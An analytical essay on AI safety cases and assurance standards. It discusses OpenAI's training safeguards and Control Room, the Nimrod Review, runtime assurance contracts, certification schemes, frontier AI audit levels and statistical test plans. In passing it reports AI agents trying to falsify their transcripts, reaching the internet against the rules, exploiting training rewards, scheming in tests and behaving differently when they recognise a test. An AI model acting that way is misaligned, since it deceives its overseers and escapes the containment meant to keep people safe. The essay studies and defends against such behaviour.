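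According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, staff and AI agents review the tasks and fix any that reward cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. OpenAI recommends setting thresholds for this behaviour and hiding the model's written reasoning from automated graders, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express. If graders saw the reasoning, training might teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose a source of evidence.

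For containment, OpenAI recommends red teaming the sandbox and every service the model could access, including stores of saved web pages. It also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, a sensible response to the July tests, in which agents looked for ways to falsify their records. The monitoring should catch nearly all known kinds of misaligned action. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

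Once the training team has written its case, another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, who include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and this responsibility counts in performance reviews.

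The alert of 27 June 2026, when on-call staff advised that a cyber test did not have to stop, offers a rough check of these rules. The automatic pause would probably not have helped, because people had responded to the alert. A more relevant rule is that OpenAI now wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the safety case. A safety case for that test would have depended on the agents being unable to reach the internet, and the alert gave strong reason to doubt this.

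OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. This explanation is fair, since a record with weaker models is little help in estimating the chance that an argument about a stronger one is wrong. A completed document under these guidelines is therefore not yet evidence of the kind of safety those industries can show.

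The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, outside assessors will also examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and OpenAI describes this work as complementing its safety cases.

The same blogger, thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that the guidelines rely on listing risks, which covers only those somebody thought of. The blogger also thinks an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This change would be easy to make and would give OpenAI more data, because attempts are more common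 than successes.

The larger objection is that nobody knows how to complete a safety case for a very capable model. A safety case must argue that its measures are enough together, as well as list them. OpenAI can still use the documents to find runs that are clearly not safe enough to continue.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation into the loss of a British military aircraft. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for thirty years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. The safety case misjudged the danger that most likely caused the fire, fuel reaching a very hot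 pipe.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. A model that has handled millions of sessions without serious harm seems safe, and the people writing its safety case may treat their work as recording what everyone already knows. Good documents also do not prove that a company is careful. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wrote after resigning that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

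Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, but he recommended shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft could use, and a new name, "risk cases", to direct attention to what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. To remedy what safety engineers call "paper safety", they propose basing the case on continuous work to find and reduce hazards, so that the document records decisions people actually made.

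Confirmation bias can affect even a team that takes the work seriously. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop once they have enough. In a related criticism, which Feakins and colleagues cite, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt says he thinks safety cases for frontier AI make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That answers Greenblatt's point about evidence, but a team can still collect a lot of evidence and interpret it too favourably.

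OpenAI's written dissent addresses the bias better, because it makes somebody responsible for looking for the opposite conclusion. The dissenter's separate risk estimate is particularly useful. If the training team puts the chance of a missed route at 2 per cent and the dissenter puts it at 20, the reviewers should not rely on the lower figure until they understand the difference. But the dissenter is still a colleague, and may share the team's assumptions or its wish to keep the run going. OpenAI could measure how well the process works by planting errors in some practice cases and counting how many the dissenters find, much as Anthropic tested its auditors with planted objectives.

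### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues also object that most work on safety cases for frontier AI has adopted the name but not enough of the method. Researchers justify the approach by pointing to its use in nuclear power and aviation, but that justification fails if they leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

AI safety cases differ most from established practice in their timing. In established practice, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In much of the AI literature, a safety case is instead an argument that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Testers fire birds at the engines, but the main reason to trust an engine is the series of design decisions that made an accident less likely.

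Developers have a good reply to part of this criticism, which is that they test finished models partly because design evidence for them is so weak. An engineer can explain how a thicker casing contains a broken blade and calculate the margin, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data alters the chance that a language model will deceive its users. The criticism still applies fully to the software around the model, where design evidence is available. OpenAI's shared package service would have been a good subject for such evidence.

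The September guidelines also address some of the criticism, because they apply during training, when OpenAI can still change the tasks, the graders or the sandbox. But Feakins and colleagues warn against making separate cases for separate stages, such as pretraining. A fault that begins in one stage may do harm only in another. For example, a deployment case that left out the rewards OpenAI's model had earned for exploiting its training environment would lack some of the best evidence about how the model might behave.

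Researchers also disagree about which harms count. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when its consequences reach that size. One practical reason for the narrow scope is that a developer with limited time should look at the worst outcomes first. But small failures can have the same causes as large ones, and they happen often enough to study. A leaked customer file would not meet the threshold, but the weakness that let it leak might also allow a much more serious failure.

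Feakins and colleagues illustrate what they want by sketching a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure is clearer than a list of test results, but the evidence has the same limits as before. Their example of risk reduction is a training method that cut scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That figure comes from sampled behaviour, so the model's awareness of being tested could distort it.

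### When a safety case expires

A safety case applies to a particular system in a particular setting, so a change to either can invalidate it. How soon that happens depends on the claim. If the supplier updates the assistant's model, the old sample no longer supports claim B. The proof behind claim A still holds, but a more capable model may be better at finding a way out of the sandbox, so the company should repeat the red teaming. If the company gives the assistant a calendar tool, the proof no longer covers every action, because invitations might carry customer data out.

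The safety case can also become invalid when nothing inside the company has changed. Someone may discover a flaw in the virtual machine that the sandbox uses, or attackers may get better tools. Beside each assumption, the company should write down which events would invalidate it and who has to act if they happen.

Dykstra suggests measuring invalidation latency, the delay between a change that undermines an assumption and when people stop relying on the assumption. OpenAI's assumption that its agents could not reach the internet had a latency of nearly eight weeks, from the first sighting of forbidden access in late May 2026 to the end of the tests in July.

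Software can shorten the delay by checking the assumptions before each important action. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract, a set of conditions that must all hold before an agent may act. The software records each condition as a pass, a fail or an unknown. Any fail or unknown blocks the action, however good the other results are. The agent may then have to retry, hand the decision to a person or stop. A reviewer's approval lapses if the rules, components, input or output change between the review and the action.

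In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's drugs. Every tool call is permitted, but the contract blocks the order until the agent refreshes the list and a qualified clinician approves. If no clinician can respond in time, the order waits. For the company assistant, the conditions might be that the latest check for outside connections was clean and less than a day old, that the monitor is the version in the proof, and that an employee has approved the current text.

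Zabolotnii compared this strict rule with one that adds up weighted warnings and refuses an action when the total reaches a threshold. The test used 174 constructed cases of a coding agent trying to write a file. With published example settings, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. After tuning in hindsight, it matched the strict rule on every case. For yes-or-no warnings, the two rules agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one warning is then enough to refuse.

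In another part of the study, a model from a different supplier wrote 124 more cases without seeing the rules, and 79 of them contained a planted failure. The strict rule accepted 35 of these because no condition checked for their problems. The cases are synthetic, and Zabolotnii does not claim that they establish safety in real use, so the proportion should not be applied to other systems. Still, a contract can only enforce assumptions that somebody has written down. It reduces the time a company relies on a known assumption after it becomes false, but does not address routes to failure that nobody listed.

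The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report from November, describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has built with some of these features. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and the software running the model sends Control Room an authorization request before producing an answer. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule first to its frontier research.

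A stop can take 35 seconds because stored permissions remain usable for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. Withdrawing the safety case may take much longer, because somebody first has to notice that one of its assumptions is false.

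## What standards certify and what they would need to require

A customer will rarely read a supplier's safety case and is more likely to see a certificate, an assessor's report or a statement that the supplier follows a standard. The value of such a document depends on what the assessor examined, how much access they had and what the product had to do to pass. Several well-known schemes could give the company's assistant a good result without establishing either of its two claims.

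### Certificates against the developer's own claims

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The developer writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions it depends on and the security functions it provides. An approved laboratory then evaluates the product against that document. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory checks the product. EAL1 involves fairly simple tests of the product's functions, while EAL7 also requires a mathematical description of the design and proofs about it.

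A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) gives more confidence in the claims of the security target but does not make those claims stronger. In 2002, Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate under requirements that assumed cooperative users and a well-managed system. The certificate was still correct for a buyer who connected the system to the open internet, but its assumptions no longer held.

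The scheme suits claim A (no customer record leaves without an employee's approval). The company could write a security target for the reference monitor, the approval screen and the mail gateway, and treat the model as a hostile source of requests outside the evaluated product. At the highest levels, the laboratory would look for proofs much like those Moon and Varshney produced for agent software. The company could not write an adequate security target for claim B (the contract summaries do not mislead staff), because it cannot describe a function that blocks misleading summaries.

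Other schemes assess the testers instead of the product. CREST, for example, accredits companies that carry out authorised attacks on their clients' systems. Accreditation is evidence that a red team is competent, but a buyer still has to find out what the team tried on the system.

### An assessed gateway for AI agents

In November 2026 the British company FIOR announced an independent assessment of its AI Gateway, which sits between AI agents and a company's systems and blocks actions that break the rules. It is a commercial reference monitor, so a buyer might hope to use it for claim A. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes the assessors' report, which the security company NCC Group completed on 9 November. The report lists no unmet claims and one in doubt, because FIOR did not satisfy the assessors that people with disabilities can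 install, use and maintain the product securely.

FIOR puts the number of claims at 72. They come from a method that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed for products with public connections, such as to the internet. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out 18 principles and breaks them into 70 claims. NCSC reviews the document every year, so a later version may include the other two.

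Most of the claims concern how the supplier builds and maintains its software. For example, developers use version control, staff need more than a password to log in to the build environment, and customers get at least a year's notice before support ends. Others concern the product itself, such as whether it has default passwords and protects its logs from tampering. The evidence can be a document, an interview or the results of the supplier's tests. The assessor then grades each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption.

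NCSC states that the method does not assess how well a product performs its intended function, even if that function is security. FIOR's gateway is intended to block unauthorised actions by agents. The result is therefore evidence that the gateway is hard to break into over the internet, but it does not show that the gateway blocks the actions it should. The method also assumes what NCSC calls a commodity threat, which roughly means attackers with widely available tools. For stronger attackers, NCSC advises developers to consider the hardware as well.

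The company would have to investigate two further points before relying on the gateway for claim A. First, the gateway controls only the requests that reach it, and the assistant may have another route out through the company's own network, which the assessors have not seen. Second, according to Biometric Update, the assessors' report documents the gateway's connections to a control service that FIOR hosts, although FIOR claims that no information leaves the customer's organisation. The report does not specify what data these connections carry. They may be harmless, but they are a possible route out through a part that the company would have to trust.

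NCSC designed the scheme to inform buyers, not to approve products. The standards company BSI says the scheme has no certificates and no minimum level because NCSC does not want buyers to rely on a certificate that may not suit their risks. A product that completes the process can still carry a label saying it has had a cyber resilience assessment, and a buyer who sees only the label could easily assume too much. The findings apply to version 26.2 of the gateway, and later releases need a new assessment. FIOR's founder says the process took under six months, so a supplier that released a new version every few months could often be selling one that nobody had assessed.

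The company could still use the report in its safety case, as evidence that an outsider cannot easily take over the monitor. NCC Group gave a fairly clean result partly because the gateway is ordinary software. It would have difficulty applying the same method to the whole assistant and confirming that the product validates its input, because no program can reliably check an email for hidden instructions.

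### A security baseline for AI systems

ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) with this difference in mind. It adopted the standard in December as EN 304 223, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards. EN 304 223 succeeds TS 104 223, which ETSI (2025) describes as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable ones. These 72 principles are unrelated to the 72 claims about FIOR's gateway.

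The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. As part of a security assessment, developers must test every model or system they release. The organisation that deploys a system must also test it before deployment, and must rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. But the standard only recommends using independent testers. It also only recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, even though earlier test results provide little evidence about a model that has changed.

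The standard doesn't specify how many tests to run, what pass rate to reach or which attacker to test against. A company could argue that it had met the testing requirement whether it sent its assistant ten attack emails or 300,000. Another provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. Nobody can show that a language model meets this requirement as literally written, because it sets no limit on the attacker and no acceptable failure rate. Assessors would have to accept something weaker, and they might differ widely in what they accept. The standard states elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they have.

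Its requirements for the software and data around the model are more useful to the company. Operators must keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and log what the system and its users do. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a customer check that it received the genuine model files. A complete inventory of connections would include services like those OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

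Conformity with this standard would mean that an organisation has the required processes, which is compliance in the sense defined earlier. How much more it means depends on the instructions given to assessors. ETSI has left these to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. If that specification requires assessors to ask how many tests a developer ran and how it chose them, certificates under the standard could support claims about failure rates.

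### How aviation ties tests to requirements

Aviation regulators already expect a closer link between tests and claims. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, assigns each program one of five levels according to how serious its failure would be. The developer writes detailed requirements, links the code to them and derives the tests from them, then measures which parts of the code the tests exercised. If the tests missed any code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

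For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the company's monitor sends a message only if an employee has approved it, the recipient matches the approval and the approval is still current. Four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which a different condition fails each time while the other two hold. An engineer can then say that every condition in the code affects the outcome, which is a stronger claim than that the program passed many tests.

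Neither part of this method works for a learned component. Nobody can link a particular weight to a requirement. Code coverage is easy to measure but uninformative, because the program that runs a neural network executes much the same instructions for any input. Testing the system on a single email could run nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the model would treat the next one.

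The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed an approach called learning assurance. The developer first defines the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the weather, altitudes and runway types that a landing camera will encounter. The developer then has to show that the training and test data represent those conditions, a requirement that takes the place of code coverage. The developer also has to estimate how well the results carry over to new data and check that the installed version behaves like the trained one. In service, a monitor checks for inputs outside the defined conditions.

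The result applies only to a stated distribution of inputs. This may be adequate for a camera, because engineers can list the weather conditions and no attacker controls them. It would also help with claim B if the company limited the claim to a few standard types of contract. It would do little for an assistant that has to resist hostile email, because an attacker's message can look like ordinary mail in every respect the developer listed.

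Aviation engineers also have a method that avoids this problem. ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with components too complex to verify fully, describes a conventional program that monitors the complex component and switches to a simpler backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The safety argument then rests mainly on the monitor and the backup. This is close to the design for claim A. The company can hold an email for approval, which makes its task easier than that of an aircraft designer, whose backup has to keep the aircraft flying.

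### Four levels of audit for AI developers

A product assessment covers one version of one product, but many risks come from the developer's other activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives cost estimates that it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
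|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilled prompting to reveal; differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
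| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, safety-related internal messages | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

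Their main argument for auditing whole companies is that an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a much riskier internal model, or may change a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. The Hugging Face breach later in the year supports this argument, because the agents responsible were in a research environment that an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

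The levels differ mostly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, while an AAL-4 audit should detect even fairly small hidden training runs. But a model is opaque even when its developer is completely honest, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-3 audit leaves uncertainty about unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. The scheme could therefore remove most of the opacity caused by secrecy while leaving much of the opacity caused by complexity. A customer should not read "very high assurance" as high confidence in everything the model does.

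The proposal's sample findings have a similar limitation. In the AAL-1 example, a three-week evaluation through the model's programming interface found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The finding includes the length of the evaluation and the type of access, which is more than many published evaluations include. But it omits the number of attempts, so a reader cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

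The auditors' independence also matters, since the audited company usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties at every level, and to be paid by someone other than the company at the higher levels. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. METR and Apollo Research, whose staff contributed to the paper, carry out such assessments and might get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The argument for outside scrutiny still holds, but someone other than the auditors should decide how much auditing is enough.

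An audit of the supplier would not cover the company's own assistant, so it could not show whether the company had connected the mail gateway correctly or given the assistant a tool it did not need.

### What counts as appropriate access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to a model but does not specify what that is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels and match each to a phrase in the code:

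- AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access and minimal information about the model. They match it to "best practice" and think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 adds grey-box access, which means limited access to internals, and substantial information. They match it to "the state of the art" and suggest it for models with significantly greater capabilities.
- AL3 gives white-box access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. They match it to "more innovative" processes and suggest it when a release depends on the evaluation.

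The matching is the researchers' own interpretation of the code. Their more lasting contribution may be treating access to the model, information about it and time as separate questions, since an evaluator can have a lot of one and little of another. METR's investigators, for example, spent only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, less time than an AAL-1 audit takes, but they saw incident records, which Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-2.

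Time limits what an evaluator can claim. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One person who takes fifteen minutes to check a transcript can check 160 in five eight-hour days. If none of them shows a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9 per cent. Twenty days without a failure would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. More staff or a reliable automatic judge would change these figures, but a short deadline would still limit how strong the result could be.

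Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. With grey-box access, an evaluator might use the model's word probabilities to calculate the chance of a rare harmful sentence, instead of sampling answers until it appears. This works only for sentences the evaluator has thought of.

The two proposals label access differently, even though Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood contributed to both. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the scores from which a model calculates word probabilities, in the black-box access of AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues count word probabilities as grey-box access. A standard should list exactly what the evaluator could see and change, because "black-box" on a certificate may or may not include these outputs.

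Wider access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size, and one who can turn off its safeguards could misuse it or leak the method. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and work on the developer's premises. Other industries already use such precautions, and the researchers think they can probably reduce the risk enough.

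### Eight requirements for a standard

A standard that gave buyers justified confidence in a claim would have to require more than any of these schemes does by itself. A report under it should contain:

1. A bounded claim, with the environment, the attacker and the failure rate that the buyer has to tolerate.
2. A list of the trusted parts, including any services that the supplier runs remotely, with evidence that every relevant action passes through the reference monitor.
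3. The number of tests, how the tester chose them, every failure, and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate.
4. For a claim that relies on several layers, the rate at which attacks got through all of them together, because separate rates can hide shared weaknesses.
5. An exact account of what the assessor could see and change, and for how long.
6. A written dissent from someone who did not prepare the case, with a separate estimate of the risk and the preparers' reply.
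7. The events that would make the result expire, and the person who has to act when one occurs.
8. A statement of what the result does not assure, next to the result itself.

Existing schemes supply several of these. A Common Criteria security target contains the bounded claim. NCSC's method separates claims that the evidence supports from claims that rest on assumptions. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Recorded dissent seems to be the least familiar to standards bodies. Neither ETSI's baseline nor NCSC's method requires it, though OpenAI has adopted a version of it for training runs.

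Any dissent among the assessors should go to the buyer along with the favourable conclusion. If only the supplier's managers see it, the buyer cannot tell whether the assessors were nearly unanimous or seriously divided. An auditor could remove confidential details but keep the probability the dissenter gave and the main reason for it.

A result can expire even if the supplier changes nothing, so assessors also need to hear about flaws and attacks found elsewhere. In May 2026 NIST planned to update its incident response practices for attacks on AI. If this leads companies to report incidents in a common form, certifiers could compare each new report with the assumptions behind the certificates they have issued. Buyers would also need a public register to check whether a certificate is still valid when they rely on it.

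### Fixing the size of the test in advance

The requirement for sample sizes needs one more rule, which is that the tester must decide how many tests to run and how many failures to allow before starting. Suppose a standard allows claim B to pass only if the tests support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of misleading summaries, at 95 per cent confidence. Several test plans achieve this:

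| Summaries checked | Misleading summaries allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% |

All three plans protect the buyer equally well, since a system that misleads 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing each one. But they differ greatly in how often they fail good systems. Under the smallest plan, a system five times better than the standard requires would fail almost half the time. A supplier confident in its product should choose the largest plan and pay for the extra checking.

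A supplier could also exploit the rules by testing again after a failure. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the system has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, so a supplier who can try ten times and publish only the best result has a 40 per cent chance of getting a pass. The standard should therefore require a record of every attempt, including attempts with other assessors. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies might similarly shop around for a favourable auditor, and they recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent it.

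The standard cannot forbid retesting, because a supplier that repairs a fault needs to test again. It could require the supplier to describe the repair and use a larger sample for the next test. The buyer could then tell whether the supplier fixed a fault or only drew a luckier sample.

### The requirements applied to claims A and B

| Requirement | Claim A: no unapproved record leaves | Claim B: summaries do not mislead staff |
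|---|---|---|
| Claim and attacker | Covers one year and an outsider who can send any email but has no login | At most 1 summary in 100 gives a trained reader a wrong date, price or obligation; ordinary contracts, no attacker |
| Trusted parts | Monitor, approval screen, mail gateway and sandbox, with evidence that no other route out exists | The model and anything that checks its summaries; complete mediation does not help |
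| Tests | A proof for the monitor; a stated number of attempts to find another route | A random sample, such as 628 summaries with no more than 2 misleading |
| Joint failure of layers | Not needed if the claim relies on no filters | The share of summaries still misleading after the second model has checked them |
| Assessor's access | All the code and network settings; no access to the model | The contracts and summaries; deeper access to look for hidden habits |
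| Dissent | An estimate of the chance that someone has missed a route | An estimate of the chance that next year's contracts will differ |
| Expiry | A new tool, connection or monitor version, or a flaw in the sandbox | A new model version, new instructions or a new type of contract |
| Not assured | Whether employees read what they approve, or whether the messages are true | Unusual contracts, and clauses that someone has worded to fool the model |

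The company could meet the whole list for claim A with a model it knows almost nothing about. For complete mediation, the assessor should report the search for other routes and the remaining doubt instead of just marking the item as met. If the company bought FIOR's gateway as its monitor, it would also have to find out what the gateway sends to FIOR.

Claim B can pass only in its narrower form. The report would then support a statement about how often summaries of ordinary contracts mislead staff, as long as the model stays the same. That statement would help a manager decide whether employees may rely on summaries for routine work, but it would not justify relying on a summary of an unusual contract worth millions. The last row of the table would have to make that limit clear.

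The list can also expose a claim that is too vague to assess. If the supplier advertised "a secure AI assistant", an assessor could not fill in even the first row. The supplier would have to make a narrower claim, and buyers could compare products by what each supplier was willing to claim.

### Cost, timing and the case for process standards

The obvious objection to such a standard is the cost of its eight requirements, which depends on the claim. Even the cheapest audit in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues would cost several hundred thousand dollars, more than most companies that deploy an assistant could afford, but their figures are for audits of frontier developers. Checking 628 summaries at fifteen minutes each would take one person about 157 hours, or four working weeks. A supplier could pay for the proof of the monitor once and share the cost among its customers, though each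 customer would still have to check its own network.

The objection is right for very strong claims. Showing that at most one in a million summaries is misleading would take about 3 million checks by people, and a standard cannot make that affordable. The supplier would have to make a weaker claim instead. The cost is high because so little is known about such rare failures.

The objection that it is too early for strict standards is stronger. Test methods for language models change every few months, and a standard that prescribed particular attacks would soon be out of date. Suppliers might also train their models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing will become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. The eight requirements avoid part of this problem because they specify what a report must contain and let the assessor choose the attacks. But this may make two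 reports hard to compare, since one red team may have been much better than the other.

Publishing the details could also help attackers, especially the list of trusted parts and the attacks that succeeded. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. This is a sensible compromise if the shorter version keeps the claim, the number of tests and the exclusions, which are of little use to attackers.

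Standards for good processes can prevent a lot of harm. Many of the failures of 2026 involved forgotten connections, shared login details and excessive permissions, which security engineers know how to avoid. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and the US National Security Agency published guidance on AI agents with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the National Law Review, these governments regard existing security models as a strong foundation. The guidance advises organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until standards mature (quoted by the AI vendor TinyFish), and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

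An organisation can follow this advice without knowing how the model works, and following it moves the system towards a design that makes claim A provable. Process standards also produce the records needed for stronger assurance. A company needs logs to calculate a failure rate and version records to tell when its test results no longer apply.

Buyers may mistake a process certificate for evidence about outcomes. Standards bodies could reduce this risk now with little effort, because several of the eight requirements only involve writing down what the assessor already knows, such as what access they had, the number of tests, the conditions of expiry and the exclusions. ETSI could begin by changing "should" to "shall" in its provisions on independent testers and on retesting after major updates, and by requiring developers to report how many tests they ran.
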